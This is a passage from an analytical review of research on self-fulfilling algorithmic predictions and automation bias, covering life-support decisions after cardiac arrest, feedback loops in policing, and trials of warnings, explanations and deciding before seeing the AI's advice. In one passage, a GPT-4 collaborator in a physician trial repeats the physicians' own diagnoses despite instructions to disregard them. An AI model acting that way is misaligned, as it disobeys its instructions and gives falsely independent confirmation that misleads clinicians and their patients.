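Borrowers in the game could change their behaviour at once, in private and without consequences for their reputation. A worker who learns that an algorithm predicts she will perform poorly is less free to change hers, because she has a contract and a supervisor. Research on teacher expectations gives a better idea of how large such effects are in ordinary life.

*Teacher Expectations*, a book chapter by the psychologist Lee Jussim, collects studies of self-fulfilling expectations in real classrooms. The effects range from 0 to 0.4, with most between 0.10 and 0.20 and an overall average between 0.07 and 0.17, depending on the method of calculation. If these figures are read as correlations, 0.10 to 0.20 corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. In Bauer and Gill's game, when investors had seen the algorithm's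 predictions, favourable ones raised repayments by 0.21 standard deviations and unfavourable ones lowered them by 0.48. On that reading, the effects in the game were about as large as those in classrooms, or somewhat larger.

Even the average effect in classroom studies may be too high. According to *Teacher Expectations*, journals are unlikely to publish a small study that finds no effect, so published small studies tend to report larger effects than large ones.

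A teacher's expectation can also come true because it was accurate. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, concluded that accuracy may explain more of the link between expectations and results than self-fulfilment does. Suppose expectations in September correlate at 0.6 with marks in June, but at only 0.15 once researchers account for the pupils' earlier marks and motivation. Most of the link then reflects what the teacher already knew. The remaining 0.15 may also partly reflect accuracy, because the teacher may have noticed something about a pupil that the researchers did not measure. It is also unclear whether self-fulfilling expectations help pupils more often than they harm them.

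A teacher's expectation can affect her pupils even if they never learn of it. An expectation can have a far larger effect when the person who holds it controls whether somebody lives.

### Withdrawal of life support

Patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest often remain in a coma. If the doctors expect severe brain damage, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and no one can find out whether the prognosis was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) examines this problem.

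Doctors in South Korea and some Italian communities rarely withdraw life support, so their patients can show what happens when treatment continues. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis. They looked for Korean and Italian patients with a similar risk of withdrawal, based on characteristics such as age, the length of the arrest and the number of unfavourable signs in European guidelines. These signs include absent pupil reflexes and severely abnormal brain activity. Under the guidelines, two or more are grounds for predicting a poor outcome.

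| Outcome after six months | Treatment withdrawn | Matched Korean patients | Matched Italian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with two or more unfavourable signs** | | | |
| Good recovery | None | None of 133 | None of 69 |
| Survival with severe disability | None | 15% | 25% |
| **All patients, whatever their signs** | | | |
| Good recovery | At most one patient | 18% of 298 | 26% of 166 |
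| Survival with severe disability | 1% | 14% | 22% |

For patients with at least two unfavourable signs, withdrawing treatment made a prediction of death partly self-fulfilling, because between 15% and 25% of similar patients survived with severe disability when treatment continued. A prediction that the patient would not regain independence would have been right whether or not treatment continued. Outcome data cannot show whether survival with severe disability is better than death, because that depends on the patient's wishes.

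The patients at risk from a mistaken prognosis are those with fewer than two signs. No patient with two or more signs recovered well, so all the good recoveries were among patients with fewer signs, and their recovery rate must have been higher than the 18% and 26% in the table. Among patients who had enough test results and whose doctors withdrew treatment, about 38% had fewer than two signs.

These outcomes were observed in real patients, but not in an experiment. Doctors may have known something about a patient that the data do not contain, which would make withdrawal look more harmful than it was. Lagebrant and colleagues also found Korean matches for only 60% of the patients and Italian matches for 33%. The matched Korean patients typically had results for two of the guideline criteria, compared with four for the patients they were matched to. They had fewer chances to show a second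 unfavourable sign, so some may have been sicker than they appeared, which would make withdrawal look less harmful than it was.

In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. All had received life support for as long as they needed it during the first four weeks. Within a year, a third had recovered well. Among patients who later recovered, 5 of 29 lacked reflexes in the pupils and corneas during the first week, and 2 of 19 showed a highly abnormal brainwave pattern. By the end of the second week, only 1 of 33 lacked the reflexes, and none of 20 showed the pattern. A doctor who acted on a single early sign could therefore have ended treatment for someone who was going to recover.

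None of the 16 German patients with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days recovered well. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if one in ten such patients could recover, there would be about a 19% chance of seeing no recoveries in a group of 16. The 202 matched Korean and Italian patients with at least two signs are stronger evidence, because if the true recovery rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no recoveries in a group that size would be less than 2%.

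Withdrawing treatment earlier appears to be more dangerous. Most patients who recover well regain consciousness within three or four days, and European guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. A study summarized in NEJM Clinician compared 459 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within three days with 1,162 similar patients whose doctors did not. In the second group, 43% survived with a good neurological outcome.

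### What experts believe and what a model would learn

Where doctors often withdraw treatment, researchers have had to ask experts what might have happened if it had continued. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists review 1,431 deaths at one US centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts discussed each case and then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued treatment.

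In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. If each of these 913 patients had had a chance of exactly 1%, only about nine would have recovered. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in 16% of cases, and at 10% or more in only 18 cases.

The experts were judging hypothetical outcomes, and they knew that the patients had died. Their pessimism may also come from working in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from such patients. Their typical estimate was below 1%, much lower than the recovery rates among the matched Korean and Italian patients, but those patients are hard to compare with the US group, which includes many early deaths from organ failure.

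The hospital evidence concerns prognoses that doctors made from tests and examinations. The examples in which an algorithm determines who receives treatment are hypothetical, like the ECMO case from Balcarcel and colleagues, or simulated, like the deaths in the study by Adam and colleagues. But a model trained on hospital records would reflect the results of doctors' decisions. Suppose 100 patients show the same sign. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80, who all die, and continue it for 20, of whom four recover. A model trained on all 100 would estimate that 4% of such patients recover.

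*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. If developers left out the 80 patients altogether, the model would learn a recovery rate of 20%. This is probably too high, because doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the patients who look worst. Elmer and colleagues point out that excluding these patients leaves a group that does not represent all patients. The true rate is between 4% and 20%, and the records don't contain enough information to narrow that range.

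### Police patrols

Police records have a similar weakness. In King and Mertens's example, the captain's extra patrols made random forecasts look right. Bauer and Gill cite a 2018 paper by Ensign and colleagues as a warning about feedback loops in algorithms that learn from such data. Two simple calculations show how the records could mislead a forecast.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records list 12 past crimes in district A and 10 in district B. If the police always patrol the district with more recorded crime, and record only the crimes they come across, they will go to A every day. After they record 100 more crimes, the count is 112 to 10. The records now appear to confirm the false forecast that A has more crime.

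Dividing patrols in proportion to past records is less extreme but still misleading. Now suppose A really has twice as much crime as B, and each district starts with 10 recorded crimes. A's count grows faster both because it has more crime and because it attracts more patrols. On average, by the time the police have recorded 100 crimes in B, they have recorded about 1,000 in A. They then send 91% of their patrols to A, which has 67% of the crime.

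These results follow from the assumptions, not from observations of any city. Crimes that residents report depend less on patrols, so including them would weaken the loop. Patrols may also deter crime, which would make a forecast of high crime partly self-defeating. To find out how strong the loop is in practice, researchers would need a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers go, such as a survey of victims.

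### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

An algorithm can influence later decisions even if nobody retrains it, because its users may learn from it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants decided whether images of dark and light cells showed a fictitious disease. For half of them, more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and for the other half it was the reverse.

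The fictitious AI classified every image correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. Its errors followed a pattern, unlike the planted errors in most experiments. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the recommendations misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 for those working alone.

Vicente and Matute ran two more experiments, each with about 200 online participants, and removed the recommendations partway through. The table shows how often participants misclassified the critical images.

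| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | |
| AI first, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| **Third experiment** | | |
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI continued to make its errors when they worked alone. How much of the effect remained is uncertain, because the error rate fell by about half in the second experiment and hardly at all in the third. Neither practising alone beforehand nor noticing that the AI made mistakes protected people from this effect. In the second experiment, 58% of the AI's users said they had noticed mistakes, as did 81% of all participants in the third.

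The AI's bias also affected how people classified images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of these five images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who had not.

One possible explanation is that participants learned a rule from the pattern of the AI's errors. When more dark cells meant disease, the AI reported disease in every image with at least 40% dark cells and in none with 30% or fewer. Its answers fit a different rule, in which disease begins somewhere between 30% and 40%. A participant who learned this rule would misclassify the critical images, see disease in the ambiguous ones and make no other errors, which is close to what happened. Random errors would not have suggested such a rule. Vicente and Matute also consider a simpler possibility, that people who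 had relied on the AI needed time to start examining the images carefully again.

Participants had reason to prefer the rule in their instructions, and nobody told them that the AI knew a better one. But they also received no feedback on which answers were right, so nothing corrected them. They worked alone only minutes after using the AI, so the experiments do not show that the effect lasts for weeks. (A 2026 follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings reduce it.)

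If the effect also occurs in real work, it weakens human supervision, because a reviewer who has learned to make the same mistakes as the AI will agree with it when she should object.

### Physicians who trusted a label over their own results

Physicians normally find out how their patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether this feedback is enough to correct a faulty AI. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

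The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet the physicians treated the supposedly sensitive patients more often and judged the drug more effective for them. The recovery numbers below are the expected values at these treatment rates.

| | Highly sensitive, according to the AI | Less sensitive, according to the AI |
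|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Expected recoveries among 30 patients | 19 | 14 |
| Average rating of the drug's effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 |

The label had become self-fulfilling. Fewer of the "less sensitive" patients recovered because fewer of them received the drug. A physician who counted recoveries in each group would have concluded that the AI was right. She could discover the error only by comparing the patients she had treated in one group with those she had treated in the other.

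That comparison would have been informative. Suppose a physician is 90% sure that the AI's label is right, and takes "less sensitive" to mean that 40% of such patients recover with the drug instead of 70%. She treats 17 of them, and 12 recover. This result is about 26 times as likely if the true rate is 70% as if it is 40%, so her confidence in the label should fall from 90% to about 26%.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was 0. The label changed how often physicians saw a recovery follow treatment, which happened about 16 times in the supposedly sensitive group and eight in the other, but this time it could not change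 how many patients recovered.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians developed an illusion of causality, meaning that they credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. But ratings for the supposedly sensitive patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and reported that recovery rate instead of the difference the drug made. This would not explain why they gave lower ratings for the other patients, so the influence of the label is better established than the illusion.

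The same research group found similar results with members of the public in 2025, so medical training did not prevent the error. But the physicians knew nothing about their patients except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. In practice, they would know the patients' histories and might be more suspicious of an experimental system. They would also learn treatment outcomes more slowly and less reliably than in the experiment, which would make a false label harder to detect.

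### Small biases that grow

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines how small human biases can grow. In experiments with 1,401 people, interacting with AI amplified biases in people's judgments significantly more than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to AI systems' tendency to exaggerate biases and to how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

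An AI can exaggerate a human bias where another person may not. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people call an ambiguous face sad 55% of the time and happy 45% of the time. An AI trained to match their answers as often as possible will exaggerate this slight tendency by calling every such face sad, because that matches their answers 55% of the time and any other policy matches them less often.

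Now suppose people move 20% of the way toward the AI's answers in each round of interaction. Their rate of "sad" answers rises from 55% to 64%, then to 71% and 77%. If they had taken advice from a person who also called such faces sad 55% of the time, the rate would have stayed at 55%. After three rounds with the AI, its answer matches 77% of human judgments instead of 55%. A developer who used those judgments to test the AI would think it had become more accurate, although neither the AI nor the faces had changed.

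## Trials of ways to improve reliance

A wrong assessment does more damage when more people follow it, so researchers have looked for ways to make people more selective about the advice they follow. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, training physicians in AI did not prevent errors, but payment and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers. In other experiments, researchers have changed when the advice appears, made people do some work before accepting it, explained it, or warned people that it may be wrong.

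Judging such a remedy takes two numbers: how much less often people follow wrong advice, and how much less often they follow right advice. For a yes-or-no question,

change in accuracy = (AI's error rate × fall in following wrong advice) − (AI's accuracy × fall in following right advice)

Suppose a remedy makes people follow wrong advice 20 percentage points less often and right advice 5 points less often. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people gain four right answers per 100 and lose four, so their total stays the same. If the AI is right 60% of the time, they gain five overall, and if it is right 95% of the time, they lose almost four. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong therefore favour any remedy that makes people more sceptical.

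When a question has more than two possible answers, someone can reject wrong advice and still answer wrongly. It is then better to compare people's accuracy with and without the remedy, separately for right and wrong advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people anchor on advice because they see it first, having them decide before they see it might reduce the anchoring. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI, which combined eight neural networks, gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing it and could then revise them.

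| | Saw the AI's output at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The table covers the findings on which radiologists are most likely to agree, because the answer key is most reliable for those. Deciding first gained four points when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right. That is a net gain only if the AI is right less than about 67% of the time, and this AI was right about 94% of the time across all findings. With so few radiologists, the four-point gain could also be due to chance.

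Deciding first seems to have worked mainly by making the radiologists ignore the AI. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Their results are therefore close to what radiologists would achieve without AI, and are weak evidence of whether people who decide first weigh advice more carefully.

The AI flags findings that score 60% or more, although a score of 59% reflects almost the same evidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of the findings that scored just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among radiologists who decided before seeing it, the rate rose from 25% to 40%. That 15-point rise must come mostly from the X-rays themselves, so the other 13 points in the first group are probably the influence of the flag. Flags had little influence on findings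 that needed urgent care, which radiologists may have examined more thoroughly.

In another experiment, physicians did benefit from deciding first. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, had physicians think aloud while making diagnoses. Some received AI advice together with the clinical information, some received it after an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Those who decided first were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least accurate. The physicians who decided first were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. This is the ideal result in terms of the two numbers, because people reject more wrong advice while still following right advice.

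Yin and colleagues attribute the benefit to the physicians reading the case more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasons. The veterinary radiologists saw only a score and a flag for each of 33 findings at a time. The theory of egocentric discounting predicts this difference, since people should give advice more weight when they can see the reasons for it. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more careful.

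*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on a chatbot that gave its opinion either before or after the physician. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. It analysed each case, compared its analysis with the physician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. The AI gave the first opinion for 27 physicians and the second for 43.

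| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median 90%) |

The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, but this appears to be the median, so 87% is the fairer figure to compare with the physicians' averages. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

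The 75% comes from the answers the second-opinion group gave before consulting the AI. Part of that group's seven-point gain may come from having a second attempt at each case, because no group revised its answers without the AI. The results also don't separate right advice from wrong advice. The closest they come is showing that this group's scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after it consulted the AI.

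Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and scoring in their 2023 trial, in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points. Those physicians could ask whatever they liked, while Everett and colleagues told physicians to paste in the whole case and gave them a full analysis. The larger benefit in Everett and colleagues' trial supports the idea that the earlier physicians often didn't see the model's best answers. However, the later physicians were also more used to chatbots. About 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

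Having physicians decide first caused another problem in the trial. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician will feel surer when the AI agrees with her, but if it has read her answer, its agreement is much weaker confirmation than an independent adviser's would be. Software could prevent this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

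### Making people do some work first

Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them with 199 online participants. One group decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion with an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought.

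Fogliato and colleagues summarise research on such designs as showing that people perform better and rely less on the AI, but take longer. Lower over-reliance is only the first of the two measures, though, because people who rely less on the AI may also reject more correct advice.

Other evidence on having people decide before they see the AI's advice is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who decided first followed wrong advice less often, a result they regard as similar to that of Buçinca and colleagues. But an earlier experiment by Fogliato's group with members of the public found that deciding first had no effect on anchoring or performance, and one by Green and Chen found only a marginal improvement in performance.

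It also matters whether an intervention adds effort to accepting advice or to rejecting it. Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers had to type a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. A hospital that wanted to reduce over-reliance would be adding effort in the wrong place if it asked doctors to justify every disagreement with an AI but not every agreement.

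When an AI is usually right, extra work also takes a lot of time for each error it catches. Suppose an AI makes five errors in 100 cases, and a 30-second pause helps people catch one in five of the errors they would otherwise accept. Pausing in every case takes 50 minutes and catches one error on average. If the software could pick out 20 doubtful cases that contained four of the five errors, pausing only in those would take ten minutes and catch 0.8 errors on average. This would keep most of the benefit in a fifth of the time, but it requires a way to identify the doubtful cases.

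### Explanations

An explanation might let people see when the advice is wrong, or it might only make the advice more persuasive, as happened in a chest X-ray experiment in Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), *Care to Explain?* Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports that 220 physicians took part, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some suggestions came with a "local" explanation, which pointed to the relevant part of the image, and others with a "global" one, which showed similar images from earlier cases.

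HCB News' *Incorrect AI advice influences diagnostic decisions* (2024) reported that, when the AI's advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians given local explanations were thus 7.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, local explanations would make physicians more accurate overall with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time, even though they did not help physicians catch errors. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a local explanation. The comparison does not show whether either kind is better than no explanation.

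*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, did include a group without explanations. The researchers showed each of 623 laypeople photographs of 12 moles and asked whether each mole was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. An image classifier classified ten of the 12 moles correctly. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the classifier's output.

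| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right predictions and the harm of wrong ones. Compared with the confidence score alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, the written explanation raised accuracy by about 2.9 points overall, though the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. On these figures, written explanations would lower accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

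Average accuracy does not account for how harmful each error is. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so the higher accuracy does not mean that people missed fewer melanomas. A person who wrongly believes a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor in time.

The written explanations could hardly have revealed the classifier's mistakes, because GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images, wrote them to justify predictions the classifier had already made. It rarely invented features, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. For example, it supported a wrong prediction of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match.

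An explanation helps people judge advice only if they find explanations of wrong answers less convincing than explanations of right ones. Suppose an AI is right five times out of six, and a layperson finds 90% of its explanations convincing when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. A convincing explanation should raise her confidence from 83% to only 84%. If she treats it as strong evidence, she will over-rely on the AI. An expert might also find 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing, but only 40% of those for wrong answers. For her, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the AI is right to 92%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 45%. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, describes a similar difference in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI. Experts can check an explanation against what they know, whereas for less experienced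 users it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

Even an accurate explanation can mislead. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of medical imaging, found that explanations improved performance when their correctness matched that of the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, people tended to agree with the AI. Someone who confirms that a shadow described in the explanation is in the image may then accept a diagnosis that doesn't follow from it.

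### Were physicians really immune?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and concluded that wrong predictions hardly affected them. These physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in photographs of various skin conditions. Working alone, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Each saw an average of 2.5 cases that the AI got wrong. If their unaided accuracy was the same on those cases, wrong advice could have spoiled at most about 44 right answers across the whole group, or 11 for each of the four formats. Replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed a physician's accuracy.

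The physicians gained 25.8 points from predictions alone and 17.7 points from predictions with written explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. But the explanations helped them recognise when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could be valuable if it led unsure physicians to ask a specialist.

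The researchers also showed half of the participants the AI's output before they made their own judgment, which made no clear difference to final accuracy among laypeople or physicians. It appeared to raise the share of "deferential" participants by about eight percentage points among laypeople (not statistically significant) and by 19 among physicians who saw written explanations. However, Xu and colleagues call a person deferential if she gave no right answers on the cases the AI got wrong. Each person saw only two or three such cases, so on a task as hard as the physicians', many people would meet this definition without following the AI. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university news article on the study, the researchers suggest that people should make their own diagnosis first and that the AI could then point out other conditions to consider.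 They have not yet tested that design.

### Which explanation format works best

How a language model presents its reasons may affect both its advice and how people use it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's real errors in the output.

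| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right and well explained | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when both it and the explanation were wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this conclusion, but the comparison with the short answer does not. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer, which gave almost no explanation.

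Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a short answer. One extra right diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five percentage points, and the gap between the two formats was 7.2 points. After adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the researchers found that radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. When the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. This second check drops the cases where AI support made the most difference, so it does not refute the first.

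The result for the list is more striking because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete, so people stop looking for others. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and only four with step-by-step reasoning. These were not all the same cases, and some wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting than others.

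In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were also more accurate with the AI's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. But this does not show that they caught more of the AI's errors. The laypeople who judged moles also became more accurate with explanations, though they followed more wrong predictions. Heatmaps likewise did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from biased models.

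### Warnings

A developer can warn people beforehand that some answers will be wrong, instead of explaining each answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments by Vicente and Matute, who reused their simulated medical task with dark and light cells. The fictitious AI was again always wrong about one kind of close case, such as images with 40% dark cells, but right about the opposite kind, with 60%. Participants later did the task without the AI.

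In the first experiment, 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the close cases. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

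| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on mirror-image cases, where it was right | Later errors without the AI, on the first kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| No information | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Warned | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Not warned | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
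| Warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warnings led people to follow less wrong advice, and people made about as many errors as before where the advice was right. But in the third experiment, the warning from the second made no significant difference while people were using the AI. Warned participants still made about eight times as many errors on the critical images as people who never had the AI.

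In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, emphasising the AI's errors worked better on average than emphasising its accuracy. They conclude that it is the better approach, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, once the AI was gone, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who never had it, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that a warning helps people avoid repeating the AI's errors after it is removed, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit remains uncertain.

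The warnings may also have done little harm because of the task. Participants could check every image against a clear rule, so a sceptical person could usually find the right answer herself. A doctor with an ambiguous scan has no such rule, and a warning might lead her to reject good advice as well as bad. Vicente and Matute note that warnings failed in some earlier studies, including one from 2023 in which people kept following wrong recommendations after learning about the AI's limitations. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) plans to vary both accuracy warnings and the order of advice in a forecasting task, which could show whether warnings work differently for people who have already committed to an answer.

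European law also relies on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

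Awareness may not be enough to meet the law's purpose. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the unwarned ones said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Both groups estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its advice on about a third of the critical images. They seem to have lacked a sign of which recommendations to doubt.

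### A signal from three other models

Qazi and colleagues tried to supply such a sign in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial they posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The design partly resembles that of the researchers' 2025 trial, but this time both groups received the errors, and only one received help in spotting them.

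To provide that help, the researchers first showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. Then, beside each recommendation, they showed an accuracy rating and a green-to-red traffic light, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

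The abstract gives only this overall difference, so neither of the two numbers is known. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 15 points on those cases. But some of it may have come from the other three, where a green light could have persuaded physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. That would be a useful reduction in under-reliance, but not in automation bias.

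The signal may have made physicians think harder, as the word "nudge" in the title suggests, but it also gave them new information. A physician who sees that three other models cast doubt on a recommendation has in effect received a second opinion, and even a perfect reasoner would score higher by using it. The trial therefore shows that physicians do better with a second adviser that can spot the first one's errors, but not that they became better at judging advice themselves.

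Researchers could separate the two explanations by occasionally showing the wrong light. If the signal makes physicians examine every case more closely, those shown a mistaken green light should catch at least as many errors as physicians who see no signal. If physicians are simply following the light, they will catch fewer errors under a mistaken green light and reject good advice under a mistaken red one. That would mean they had shifted their reliance from ChatGPT to the traffic light. Another group could see only ChatGPT's test scores, which may have worked against the signal because a high score on standard tests does not reflect ChatGPT's accuracy on a set of recommendations of which half are wrong.

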